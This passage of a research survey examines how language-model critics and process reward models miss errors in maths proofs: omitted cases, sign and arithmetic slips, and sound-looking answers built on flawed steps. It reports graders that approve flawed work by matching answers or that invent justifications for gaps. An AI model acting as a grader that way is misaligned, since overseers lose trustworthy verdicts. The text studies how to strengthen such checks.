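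In the other example, from analysis, the solver had to construct a function that belongs to Lᵖ but not to L^q for any q other than p. A function g belongs to Lᵖ if the integral of |g|ᵖ is finite. On the positive real numbers, for instance, the integral can be infinite because g grows too fast near 0 or because it shrinks too slowly towards infinity. A complete construction needs both a suitable spike near 0, which keeps g out of L^q for every q above p, and a suitable tail, which does the same for every q below p.

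One solver's function failed when q was below p. GPT-5.2 Pro caught the error, explained why the function failed, and gave the proof 0.5, well short of a pass. Gonzalez and colleagues treat that score as too lenient, and experts did give lower marks for this problem, including 0.25 for a proof by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that never considered q below p.

The difference between the two examples may depend on what a grader can test. The analysis solver made a claim about a specific function, which a grader can check by working out an integral. The flaw in the graph proofs is easier to overlook because a grader has to ask where the argument uses connectedness. Two hand-picked examples can't establish this explanation, but it fits the pattern in the table above.

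### How often do solvers leave out cases?

In *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?*, Yang, Tazwar and colleagues (2026) counted missing edge cases in model-written proofs. Each of the 34 tasks, taken from 11 robotics papers, is to prove that an algorithm's route is within a certain factor of the best possible route. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Qwen3.5 attempted every task with different amounts of help. A language model first classified the errors, and humans then checked the classifications.

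These are the counts without a special reasoning template:

| Information given to the solver | Missing edge cases | All logical errors | Omitted or contradicted constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and algorithm | 24 | 272 | 106 |
| Also the key lemmas | 19 | 230 | 82 |
| Also the correct multiple | 32 | 285 | 69 |
| Also both | 29 | 222 | 57 |

Without extra help, the four models left out about one edge case per six attempts. Across all runs, including those with a reasoning template, missing edge cases made up 210 of 1,994 logical errors (about 11%), far fewer than unsupported inferences.

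The last column is separate because Yang and colleagues class those errors as hallucinations. It includes both constraints that the solver ignored and constraints that it contradicted, so it isn't a count of omissions alone.

Extra information nearly halved constraint errors but had little effect on edge-case errors, possibly because a solver with a better plan gets further into the proof and has more cases to cover. The table may also undercount omissions, since the model that classified the errors may have overlooked some.

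Solvers also often applied a lemma without checking its conditions. For example, route-planning proofs often skip places the route has already visited. This never makes the route longer if the direct path between two places is never longer than a detour, but some problems don't guarantee that.

### Does every check leave something unchecked?

Yin (2026) argues in *Grading the Graders* that every checking scheme leaves some assumption unchecked, and that errors of completeness go unnoticed there. Yin distinguishes two guarantees. Let C be the set of answers that a solver proposes, and let P(x) mean that x satisfies the problem.

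- **Correctness:** every c in C satisfies P(c).
- **Completeness:** every x that satisfies P(x) is in C.

Showing that a proposed answer is correct doesn't show that it is complete, or vice versa. Substituting x = 2 into x² = 2x confirms that 2 is a solution but doesn't test 0, so it can't show that 0 is missing. In a similar example from Yin, a system proposed a = 2 for a problem whose full answer was {0, 2}, and a = 2 passed a substitution check. A program that solves for the whole set and compares it with the proposed answer would catch the omission.

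Yin extends the argument to formal proof. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a given statement, but someone has to write that statement. Yin's example is Safe, which uses Lean to check a solution step by step. A language model writes the statements, and nothing checks that together they cover every case. If each step of the shortened proof above had its own Lean statement, Lean could confirm all four statements.

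Yin's experiments are small and use one family of models. Yin built a system that splits a problem into parts, solves them and checks the results with symbolic algebra. On 20 problems, it got 16, 15 and 13 right in three runs, while the same language model alone got all 20 right every time. In a run where the checker tested sampled values, it wrongly passed three answers, each time because the sample didn't include the value or interval that would have exposed the error. Yin acknowledges that this blind spot follows from the definitions of substitution and sampling, so the experiments illustrate it more than they test it.

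For a checker that tests only the proposed answers, the argument is sound. It is less general in three respects.

A language-model critic reads the problem as well as the answer, so it can find a missing solution by solving the equation itself. GPT-5.2 Pro did something similar when it found that a function failed for q less than p. Such critics may tend to miss omissions, but that doesn't follow from the definitions.

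The unchecked part can also become very small. If someone gives Lean the whole theorem as a single statement, that 6 divides n³ − n for every integer n, Lean will reject any proof that lacks the third case. A person then needs only a few seconds to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, for instance that it covers negative integers. This limits the practical force of the argument but doesn't contradict it, because Yin accepts that formal systems can guarantee completeness within a defined area.

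Finally, a checker that takes a false premise for granted will miss that error for the same reason. The argument explains why a particular checker misses a particular error, but it doesn't show that omissions are harder to notice than errors on the page.

### Noticing what is absent

Evidence from outside mathematics suggests that they are. For *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, then asked them to list what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed code changes. The scores below, for 4 of the 14 models, are F1 scores in the textbook sense:

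| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, extended reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 |

Three models also had to find lines that the researchers had added to poems and code changes at the same rate. They scored close to 99.5 on the poems and at least 86.2 on the code. Their scores for missing lines were about 57 points lower on average. The comparison probably overstates how much harder missing lines are to find than added ones, because the added lines came from Harry Potter and would look out of place in a poem or a code change.

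Fu and colleagues suspect that models overlook missing lines because of the attention mechanism, which lets a model draw on earlier parts of its input. A removed line leaves nothing there to attend to. When they put a placeholder wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This fits their explanation, but a placeholder also shows the model where to look, so it would probably help whatever the cause.

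Models were worse at noticing missing lines when fewer were missing. If the same holds for proofs, a single missing case would be among the harder omissions to notice. Extended reasoning raised scores by only 7.9% and used about 8,000 extra tokens per document.

A critic's task is harder than this in one way, because it has no complete proof to compare with the one it is reading. But the cases in a proof often follow a pattern. After n = 3k and n = 3k + 1, readers can predict n = 3k + 2, much as they can spot the missing 121 in 117, 125, 129. Such patterns may be why most models did better on number sequences than on poems, although the poems were also about three times as long.

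Fu and colleagues ask whether people can rely on language models as judges if the models can't detect missing information. They didn't test the models on proofs, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier, but the high miss rates for missing prerequisites in PRMBench raise the same concern.

### Listing the requirements before reading

A critic that reads the proof first may accept the solver's choice of cases without checking that it is complete. One remedy is to show the critic only the problem at first and have it list what any proof must cover: every condition, both directions of an equivalence, the boundary values and the full range of each variable. The critic then checks the whole proof against the list.

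The list of cases shouldn't assume a particular method, because the critic would then reject valid proofs that use a different one. For n³ − n, the list should include all integers, including 0 and the negatives, but it shouldn't require a separate case for each remainder modulo 3, since a proof by induction doesn't need them. Once the critic has identified the solver's method, it can add what that method requires. For example, an induction that starts at 0 and works upwards still has to deal with negative integers.

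Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested instructions that partly address this problem. With a general grading prompt, GPT-OSS-120B accepted an olympiad proof after inventing a central justification that the solver had left out. With a prompt called Proof Repair, the same model found that the case analysis was incomplete. Proof Repair asks the critic what it would have to change to make the proof correct and lists a missing case as one sign of trouble. It also tells the critic to reject any proof that needs repair, so the critic still fills the gap but counts it against the proof.

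Proof Repair is one of 12 prompts that Naik and colleagues developed by automated search on 140 flawed proofs. For all but 3 of the proofs, at least one prompt led GPT-OSS-120B to the right error. With the strictest prompt alone, which requires the solver to handle "all edge cases and boundary conditions", the model found 108. The search refined the prompts on these same proofs, so the figures are probably too high for new ones. Individual prompts also produced false alarms on up to 37.3% of valid proofs.

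Naik and colleagues don't report how many of the 140 errors were omissions, so the gain for missing cases is unknown. None of the prompts includes an instruction for the critic to make a list before reading the proof.

*STELLAR COLOSSEUM*, by Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026), adds a check of the whole proof. In this system from Google Research, many model instances plan a long proof, write its sections and review each section separately. A global verifier then reads the original problem and the complete proof. Among other things, it looks for omitted cases, checks boundary cases and compares the conclusion with the original theorem. It must read to the end even if it finds a fatal gap early. Several reviewers do this independently, and the proof is rejected if any of them finds a concrete fatal defect, even if all the others approve it.

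The system writes the plan before the proof, so the plan works a little like a list of requirements. If the plan leaves out a case, every section can pass its own review and the proof will still be incomplete. The global verifier therefore has to compare the proof with the original problem, not just with the plan.

Lin and colleagues report results only for the whole system, and no published run leaves out only the global check. On TCS-Bench, a set of 300 theorems from research papers in theoretical computer science, Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 30.3% alone and 54.0% with the system. Some of that gain may come from the global check, but the system also explores strategies, divides up the work and revises failed proofs.

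A second run, with Gemini 3.7 Flash, proved 55.0% of the theorems. When the researchers used the first run's internal verifier to choose between the two proofs of each theorem, the score rose to 64.7%, so the verifier's judgments were useful. Choosing with eight fresh critiques by Gemini 3.7 Flash instead gave 71.0%, and a perfect choice would have given 77.3%.

These figures cover all kinds of errors. They also depend on an automated grader, which had a correct proof of each theorem for comparison but could still have overlooked a missing case.

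## Do critics catch calculations that only look right?

A critic is much more likely to catch a miscalculation if it redoes the calculation than if it only reads it. Suppose a solver writes 48 × 37 = 1,766. The correct product is 1,776, but 1,766 looks right at a quick glance because it is close to 50 × 37 = 1,850 and ends in the correct digit (8 × 7 = 56).

A digit-sum check exposes the error. A whole number leaves the same remainder when divided by 9 as the sum of its digits does. By this rule, 48 leaves 3 and 37 leaves 1, so their product must leave 3 × 1 = 3. The digits of 1,766 add up to 20, which leaves 2. But 1,866, which is off by 90, would have passed all three checks, so someone has to do the multiplication to rule out an error like that.

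Sign errors can be even harder to see because every digit is right. *LinAlg-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of linear algebra problems, tags them separately in its analysis of 1,156 wrong answers and defines them as values with the correct magnitude and the wrong sign. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) uses the same definition and describes a typical case, in which a solver computing a determinant by cofactor expansion flips the sign of the third term.

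The proof about n³ − n can go wrong in the same way. Here is a spoiled first step:

1. Factor the expression: n³ − n = (n − 1)(n² − n) = (n − 1)n(n + 1).

The minus sign in n² − n should be a plus. As written, the middle expression expands to n³ − 2n² + n, which differs from n³ − n by 2n(n − 1). That difference is zero only when n is 0 or 1, so the first equality fails for every other integer. For example, when n = 2, the left side is 6 and the middle expression is 2.

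The line still looks like correct algebra. Both sides are cubic and start with n³, n − 1 is a factor of n³ − n, and the first equality holds when n is 0 or 1. The second equality is also false, but its error cancels the first, so the solver ends up with the correct factorisation and the rest of the proof is sound. Changing one sign fixes the line. If the solver had continued from the wrong expression instead, it would have reached n(n − 1)², which isn't always divisible by 6.

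To catch the error, a critic has to expand (n − 1)(n² − n) itself and compare the result with n³ − n.

### Small models that can add but miss a wrong sum

A model that can do a calculation may not use that ability when it checks one. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) examined the internal workings of four small language models to find out why. The word problems required adding two single-digit numbers, such as 5 + 8. Each model read a solution that stated the sum and then the final answer, and had to complete a sentence saying whether the solution was valid.

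The researchers planted a wrong number in one of three ways:

- in the sum only ("5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples.")
- in the final answer only ("5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples.")
- in both places ("5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples.")

They paired each flawed solution with a correct one, and a model got credit for a pair only if it judged both correctly.

| Model | Wrong sum only | Wrong final answer only | Same error in both |
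|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3 Mini, 3.8 billion | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

All four models gave the right sum every time when asked to complete the equation themselves. Qwen2.5-Math almost never rejected a correct solution, so its 3.4% means it accepted about 96% of the solutions with the same error in both places.

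The models seem to have been checking whether the two numbers matched. Bertolazzi and colleagues found attention heads (components that pass information between positions in the text) that responded strongly when the digits of the sum and the final answer agreed, and called them consistency heads. In one experiment, they recorded the activity of a few of these heads while a model read a solution with mismatched numbers, then substituted it while the model read a solution with the same error in both places. The models then rejected many more of the flawed solutions. But the researchers had to amplify the substituted activity more than threefold, so the experiment is stronger evidence that these heads can control the verdict than of how much they normally control it.

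Timing may explain why the models didn't use the correct sum. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the checking took place in the middle ones. The researchers trained a simple classifier to read the correct sum from each model's internal state, and in most models it succeeded only in the later layers. In Phi-3 Mini, it had some success in the middle layers. Phi-3 Mini was also the best at catching matching errors, which fits the explanation, though it is only one model.

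The researchers also copied the internal state from layer 22 of the general Qwen model (not the Math version) back into layer 1, which made the correct sum available earlier. They report that accuracy on matching errors improved by around 81%, presumably meaning percentage points, since they describe the gap as effectively closed.

These results are weak evidence of how often current critics miss arithmetic errors. The models were tiny by today's standards, the sums were trivial, and the models had to give their verdict immediately. A critic that writes out its working puts the correct sum into the text, where every layer can use it for the rest of the verdict. The findings are more relevant to PRMs that return a score without written working, although Bertolazzi and colleagues didn't test any.

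### GenPRM

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, trained a PRM to check each step in four stages:

1. It writes an analysis of the step.
2. It writes a Python script to test the step.
3. A computer runs the script and returns the output.
4. The PRM reads the output and answers "Yes" or "No". The probability of "Yes" is the step's score.

For the spoiled factorisation, the script could expand both sides and print the difference, 2n² − 2n. If the PRM had marked the line correct in its analysis, this output would contradict it, and the PRM could correct itself before giving a verdict. Zhao and colleagues saw this kind of self-correction in the model that generated their training examples.

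GenPRM was trained on only 23,000 examples. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 75.2 on ProcessBench with one attempt per step and 80.5 with its scores averaged over eight attempts. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 78.3. The 32-billion-parameter version of GenPRM reached 82.6 with eight attempts, still below o1-mini's 87.9.

The team switched off parts of the procedure to see where the improvement came from. These are the scores for the 7-billion-parameter version with eight attempts. The model in the first row was trained on the same solutions but without any analysis or code.

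| What the PRM does before its verdict | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.0 |
| Writes code but doesn't run it | 61.5 |
| Writes code and runs it | 66.5 |
| Writes an analysis | 79.3 |
| Writes an analysis and code but doesn't run the code | 79.9 |
| Writes an analysis and code and runs the code | 80.5 |

Most of the gain comes from the written analysis. Running the code adds 5 points when the PRM has no analysis, but only 0.6 when it has one, and a difference that small could be due to chance.

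The ablation may understate how much running code helps catch miscalculations, because it doesn't report scores for calculation errors alone. ProcessBench contains errors of every kind, including unjustified claims and misread problems, which a script can't do much about. Many of its calculations are also short enough to redo in writing, and code probably helps more with long ones.

### Keeping the mathematics separate from the code

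Code written to check a calculation can itself be wrong. For example, a loop may stop one value too early, or rounding may make two equal numbers look different. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 == 0.3 is false because of rounding, so a script that makes this comparison would raise a false alarm. Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AMTFV* that models often have to deal with such details before they have worked out exactly what to check. When a check fails, it is hard to tell whether the mathematics or the program is wrong.

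In their system, a checking model describes the needed calculation in mathematical terms, then pauses. A second model translates the request into a call to a tool such as SymPy, a program for exact algebra, and the checking model continues once it has the result.

In their example, a chocolate bar costs c and a vanilla bar costs c + 2. Jamie buys one chocolate bar and three vanilla bars, Kevin buys five chocolate bars, and the proposed total is 8c + 6. The checking model asks for the difference between the total in the problem and the proposed one:

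c + 3(c + 2) + 5c − (8c + 6)

SymPy simplifies this to c. The difference should be 0, so the proposed total is wrong. The correct total is 9c + 6.

Zou and colleagues tested AMTFV on 170 competition problems with seven model configurations. It corrected 18.4% of wrong answers and made 2.8% of right ones wrong. ProgCo, an earlier method in which the model checks answers with programs, corrected 9.4% and made 3.7% wrong. A ProgCo variant that also feeds back results from running Python corrected 12.2% and made 4.2% wrong. AMTFV helped little on problems where it requested at most one calculation.

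A related system checks the solution as well as the answer. Zou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction*, split each solution into claims and have a model check them in order, with tools where needed. Another model reworks the solution from the first claim that fails. If the problem asks for all solutions, the claims to check include "every solution has been found".

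On the same 170 problems, this system raised the average accuracy of four models from 42.2% to 63.8%, while the best competing method reached 50.3%. It fixed 152 of the 393 wrong answers and made 5 of the 287 right ones wrong. With one of the models, however, it used about 89,000 tokens per problem, while the best competing method used about 36,000.

Both papers measure whether the final answer improves, so their results don't separate finding errors from fixing them. They also group miscalculations with other mistakes. The ProgCo baselines in the second paper give the clearest evidence about running code. Feedback from Python raised ProgCo's average accuracy from 45.6% to 49.4%, and all four models improved.

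### Testing algebra at random points

A critic can often test an equation by substituting a number for the variable instead of expanding it, but a wrong equation can pass for some numbers. The spoiled factorisation passes at n = 0 and n = 1, and the proposed price of 8c + 6 passes at c = 0. Choosing the number at random from a large set makes such a coincidence unlikely.

Suppose a solver claims that two polynomials in one variable are equal, and neither has degree above d. If the claim is false, their difference is a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere and has degree at most d. Such a polynomial is zero at no more than d points. If the critic picks a number at random from a set of size S, the false claim therefore passes with probability at most

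d / S.

For degree 4 and a set of 1,000 numbers, this is 4/1,000, or 0.4%. With two independent picks, it falls to 0.0016%. In the spoiled factorisation, the difference 2n(n − 1) is zero only at n = 0 and n = 1, so a random integer from 1 to 1,000 would expose the error unless it was 1.

By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, the same bound holds for polynomials in several variables if d is the total degree and the critic picks each variable's value independently from the set. The lemma assumes exact arithmetic, because rounding can hide a small difference or create a false one.

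Checking a polynomial identity in one variable at enough points proves it. A non-zero polynomial of degree at most d can't be zero at d + 1 different points, so two cubics that agree at four points must be identical. A critic could confirm the correct factorisation of n³ − n by checking it at n = 0, 1, 2 and 3.

The bound doesn't apply to other kinds of claim. For instance, the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime holds for every integer n from 0 to 39 but fails at n = 40, where the value is 41². A solver who offers a list of examples as proof of such a claim has made a logical error even if every calculation is right. IneqMath therefore has one judge for conclusions drawn from particular values and another for arithmetic.

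### Correct calculations of the wrong thing

Recomputing a step only helps if the critic computes the right quantity. In the problem about Alice and Bob's coloured balls, the solver correctly simplified 5/30 to 1/6 but had counted five favourable outcomes instead of ten. A critic that only redid the division would accept the wrong answer, but one that listed all thirty outcomes would find the error.

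A misread problem is harder to catch because the critic may misread it too. Suppose the solver in the chocolate problem reads "c + 2" as "2c" and gets c + 3(2c) + 5c = 12c. If the critic makes the same mistake when it writes its request, SymPy will return a difference of 0, and the critic will accept the answer with more confidence.

Formal proof has the same weakness. *MAGENTA* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that solves a problem in ordinary language, translates the problem and answer into a Lean statement, and tries to prove it. In one competition problem, the solver got π⁷ where the correct expression had π⁶. The proof attempt failed, a judge traced the failure to the mathematics, and the system sent the problem back to the solver. But Lean can't check whether the statement matches the original problem. A language model therefore compares the two before any proof attempt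 and rejects statements with altered constants or missing conditions. Leang and colleagues call the result a "soft certificate" because this comparison can be wrong.

*ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad combinatorics problems, includes a similar audit for checking code. A language model compares the problem with the reference answer, the plan for the check and the program, to see whether the program still tests the same mathematical claim. If only the program is at fault, it goes back for rewriting.

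### When the critic copies the solver's result

A critic can also appear to recompute a step when it has only repeated the solver's number. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) searches for small programs that can judge model outputs, and one of its starting checks tests whether the final answer agrees with a number stated near the end of the response. A solution containing "48 × 37 = 1,766, so the answer is 1,766" would pass, although the correct product is 1,776. The consistency heads make much the same comparison, but this check is written in Python.

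Longer scripts can have the same flaw. A script that starts from (n − 1)(n² − n) and simplifies it to n(n − 1)² does correct algebra but never tests whether the expression equals n³ − n. To be useful, the script has to start from n³ − n or from the problem itself.

Written analysis is just as easy to copy. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) instructs the critic not to treat a statement as confirmed "merely because it looks standard or plausible". A step stays open until the critic can give direct reasoning, a proof or a precise source for it. For a calculation, a simple safeguard would be to hide the solver's result until the critic has computed its own.

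### How many misses are calculation errors?

Strong critics still miss some calculation errors, but these are now a minority of their misses. In AdvancedMathBench, they account for 15 of GPT-5.5's 112 misses and 32 of Intern-S2's 251, or about 13% for each model. The test set contains at least the 32 calculation errors that Intern-S2 missed, so GPT-5.5 missed at most 47% of the calculation errors in it.

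GPT-5.5 rarely makes such errors itself. Kong and colleagues attribute only 1 of its 94 failed proofs to a calculation error, compared with 11 of 177 for Intern-S2. GPT-5.5 may therefore resemble the small models in *The Validation Gap*, which could add correctly but still accepted wrong sums. But as noted earlier, GPT-5.5's errors as a solver and as a critic aren't directly comparable.

A critic might still miss some of these errors after redoing the calculation. If a solver takes a probability from the wrong row of a table, as in the example from Kong and colleagues, a critic that redoes the arithmetic with the same row will get the same wrong result.

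## Does a correct final answer hide bad reasoning?

A correct final answer often hides bad reasoning. In two human-labelled collections, about half of the correct answers to hard problems came with flawed reasoning, and many critics accept such solutions. There seem to be two main causes. Many PRMs are trained on labels that a program derives from final answers, so they never learn to flag a bad step that leads to a correct answer. Also, a critic that has the correct answer may check the reasoning less carefully once it finds that the solution's answer matches.

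The theorem about n³ − n illustrates the problem if we rephrase it as a question with an answer: what is the largest whole number that divides n³ − n for every integer n?

1. Factor the expression: n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1).
2. One of n − 1 and n is even, and one of the three factors is a multiple of 3. So 2 and 3 both divide the product.
3. A number divisible by a and by b is divisible by ab. Hence 6 divides the product.
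4. When n = 2, n³ − n = 6, so no larger number always works. The answer is 6.

Step 3 uses the false rule from earlier, which leaves out the word "coprime" and so fails for 4 and 6. The rule holds for 2 and 3, so the solver still gets the right answer. A program that checks only whether the answer is 6 will mark this solution correct.

### How common are such solutions?

In ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues found a flawed step in 3.5% of solutions with correct final answers on GSM8K (grade-school problems), 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The true shares may be higher, because the experts who labeled the steps could see the reference answers and may have checked less carefully once a solution's answer matched.

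In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar share in solutions by the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Mathematics graduate students checked the reasoning, with three rounds of review.

| Source of problems | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary contest | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 |
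| OpenMathReasoning, a training dataset | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| **Total** | **146** | **117** | **58** |

The standard was strict, since one unjustified step was enough to fail a solution. The annotators also had a category for guesses, such as spotting a pattern in a few examples and never proving it. A guess can easily produce the answer to an olympiad problem, which may help explain the zero. (The paper's text puts the share of flawed OpenMathReasoning solutions at 57.7%, but its table gives that figure as the share of right answers with sound reasoning.)

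The gap between answers and reasoning matters less on easy problems. Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared reward models trained on human step labels with ones trained on final answers. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two performed about equally on GSM8K. If only a few percent of right answers on GSM8K hide a flaw, the two kinds of label are nearly the same.

It is unclear how often the newest solvers reach correct answers through bad reasoning. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) had a Qwen3.6 model judge solutions that reached the right answer on four sets of competition problems. It approved 61.6% of those by older Qwen2.5 solvers and 94.8% of those by newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 solvers. The newer models may reason better, but their flaws may also be harder to spot, and the same judge missed most of the errors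 the researchers planted in the reasoning.

### Labels made from final answers

The *Math-Shepherd* team wanted to train a PRM without paying people to label steps. Their method, now widely used and often called Monte Carlo estimation, labels a step like this:

1. A program gives a language model the problem and the solution up to and including that step.
2. The model continues the solution eight times, independently.
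3. If at least one continuation reaches the right final answer, the step gets the label "good". If none does, it gets "bad".

A softer version uses the share of continuations that succeed as the label. The method produced labels for about 440,000 solutions. Wang, Li and colleagues define a good step as one that could lead to the right answer, and acknowledge that this definition adds some noise.

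The noise can be severe. Suppose a step is wrong, but the model notices and repairs the error in a share p of its continuations. The chance that the step gets the label "good" is

1 − (1 − p)⁸.

| Continuations that repair the error | Chance that the wrong step gets the label "good" |
|---|---|
| 5% | 34% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 30% | 94% |
| 50% | 99.6% |

These figures apply to a single step with a fixed repair rate. If 30% is an average over many steps, the share of wrong labels will be lower than 94%. In the extreme case where the model always repairs 30% of the wrong steps and never repairs the rest, only that 30% get the wrong label.

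Some errors don't even have to be corrected for the final answer to be right. A model that continues from step 3 above can apply the false rule and still answer 6, so nearly every continuation will succeed.

A stricter threshold would reject more wrong steps, but also more correct ones. If a step needed four successful continuations out of eight to pass, a wrong step with a 30% repair rate would pass only 19% of the time. But a correct step in a hard problem may also lead to the right answer in only 30% of continuations, and the program would then label it bad 81% of the time. The method can't distinguish a repaired error from a hard problem, because it measures only how often the model succeeds.

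### What PRMs learn from these labels

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, ran into this problem while building the Qwen PRMs. They tried thresholds from one success to seven, and the trained PRMs got worse as the threshold rose. They also compared PRMs that had learned from different kinds of label:

| Source of labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
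|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations (the team's data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model judging each step | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The second and third rows are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in how the same solutions were labeled. Human labels gave the best results on ProcessBench with the least data, even though they cover only MATH problems.

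The PRM in the second row did poorly on both flawed and sound solutions to hard problems, as the argument about thresholds would predict. On Omni-MATH, it located the first error in 12% of flawed solutions and passed only 54% of sound ones, compared with 30% and 86% for the PRM trained on human labels. On easy GSM8K problems, however, the PRM trained on continuation labels had the higher F1 (74.0 against 68.2).

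If answer-based labels train a PRM to accept errors that still lead to a right answer, it should do especially badly on flawed solutions with right answers. ProcessBench has 514 such solutions outside its GSM8K subset, which has only seven. Zhang and colleagues report how often each PRM located the error in them. The rates for solutions with wrong answers follow from their overall figures. Each column in the table below shows the average across the three harder collections, weighted equally.

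| PRM | First error found, wrong answer | First error found, right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, Math-Shepherd's labels | 11.5% | 5.0% |
| 7 billion, human labels | 38.4% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 60.3% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 69.4% | 67.9% |

When the final answer was right, the detection rate of the PRM trained on continuation labels fell by more than half, while the other PRMs' rates changed little. This is good evidence that the labels caused the drop, although the first two PRMs also learned from different problems and solutions. It also suggests that a right answer doesn't have to distort a PRM's scores.

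The two Qwen PRMs did learn partly from continuations. To clean up the labels, Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge each solution too, and kept it only if both methods put the error in the same place. In one experiment, this filter kept about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on the filtered data did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on the full set with the judge's labels.

### Why best-of-N tests hid the problem

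In a best-of-N test, a PRM scores N solutions to each problem, and researchers check whether the highest-scoring solution has the right final answer. For years, this was the usual way to evaluate PRMs. The test gives a PRM full credit for picking the solution with the false rule, and a PRM that rejects that solution can lose points if the alternatives have wrong answers.

In the comparison of label sources, the team's continuation labels came first in best-of-8 and human labels third, but human labels were far ahead on ProcessBench. The best-of-8 differences are small, and taking the most common answer among the eight solutions scored 66.2%, higher than all four PRMs. A researcher who looked only at best-of-8 would have had no reason to suspect a problem with continuation labels.

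Zhang and colleagues also found that four publicly available PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. The product and minimum rules depend heavily on the lowest score, so these PRMs were largely grading the answer. For PRMs trained on continuations, the last step's score alone gave better best-of-8 results than either rule.

### Critics that check the answer first

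Even prompted critics with no training on step labels can miss bad reasoning behind a correct answer. They can solve the problem themselves, see that the answers match, and then accept doubtful steps.

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested this with 1,001 solutions that have right answers and planted flaws. The team deleted a step, shuffled the steps, removed a premise from the problem, or had a model write an empty, circular argument. The problems come from GSM8K and MATH, and nine reasoning models solved at least 94.7% of them. As graders, the same models gave full marks to many of the flawed solutions:

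| Grader | Flawed solutions with right answers that got full marks |
|---|---|
| GPT o1 | 74.8% |
| GPT-5 | 48.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.6% |

They gave full marks to at most 2.6% of solutions with wrong answers. But those solutions contained different flaws, such as arithmetic mistakes and wrong formulas, which may be easier to notice than a missing step. So the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the final answer.

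Some of the planted flaws are also debatable. In one problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution says that 40 miles remain after the first stop, so he rode 25 miles between stops. It leaves out the subtraction 40 − 15, but DeepSeek R1 gave it full marks because it assumed the solver had done it internally. Many teachers would do the same. The grading instructions told the models to penalise logical leaps, but 195 human participants who worked on the easier problems were also close to chance on missing steps.

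GPT-5.4's explanation of how it graded a solution with scrambled steps is an example of answer-checking. The model first noted that the final answer was correct, then recalculated every value and concluded that there was "no real logical flaw". Sun and colleagues found many similar cases, and others where the model noticed something odd and invented a justification. However, a language model sorted the explanations, and it agreed with human annotators only about three quarters of the time.

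### Changing the answer and keeping the reasoning

A better test is to change only the final answer. Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that four open-weight models had accepted and added 1 to each final answer. The models reversed between 50.5% and 87.3% of their verdicts, so the correct answers had helped the flawed solutions pass.

This still doesn't prove that the right answer made the models read less carefully. A solution whose last line doesn't follow from its reasoning deserves rejection even if the critic misses the original flaw.

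Taşaltı and colleagues separated these possibilities further. They took 720 solutions with correct final answers, to problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese, and used a program to make small edits to them. Three models then judged every version.

| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash accepted | Qwen3.6 accepted | DeepSeek-R1 distilled to 8 billion parameters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
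| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed mid-solution, right answer | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Same wrong answer put in wherever the right one appeared | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the middle of the reasoning made no measurable difference to acceptance. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning while keeping the answer lowered acceptance by 3 to 8 points. But changing the final answer alone lowered it by 75 points for V4-Flash and 64 for Qwen3.6.

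The solutions in the last row contain more errors than those in the row above, yet the two larger judges accepted them more often. These judges seem to have partly checked whether each solution was consistent with itself, much as the small models in *The Validation Gap* checked whether two numbers matched. V4-Flash still rejected three quarters of these consistent but wrong solutions, so it probably also compared the answer with its own.

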